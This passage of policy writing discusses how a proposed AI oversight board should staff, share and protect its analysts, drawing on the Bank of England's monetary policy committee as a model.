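Analysts who work for individual members can divide a board. At the Bank of England, witnesses before the parliamentary committee spoke of "two sides", and the settlement gave one side its own economists. The AI board could reduce this risk by assigning its three analysts to models rather than to individual members, and by sending everything they write to all nine members. Kohn described such sharing as a principle of the Bank's committee, so that every member came to the policy meeting with the same information.

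Deciding where the analysts should come from is also hard. If they are on loan from the main staff, they will return to a head who controls their promotion and may remember their criticism. If they are permanent, they may outlast the members and influence them as the main staff could. Hiring outsiders on four-year contracts avoids both problems, but the contracts end just as the analysts have learned the work, and AI companies will be hiring. The board would have to accept losing some analysts to those companies, or pay them to stay out of the industry for a period, as it does for the head of staff.

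Analysts who answer to the members also need protection from members who favour a company, so an outside body should rule on any dismissal. This protection matters more if the board publishes papers under the staff's names, because an evaluator who can be fired for an unwelcome paper will be even more cautious if everyone knows she wrote it.
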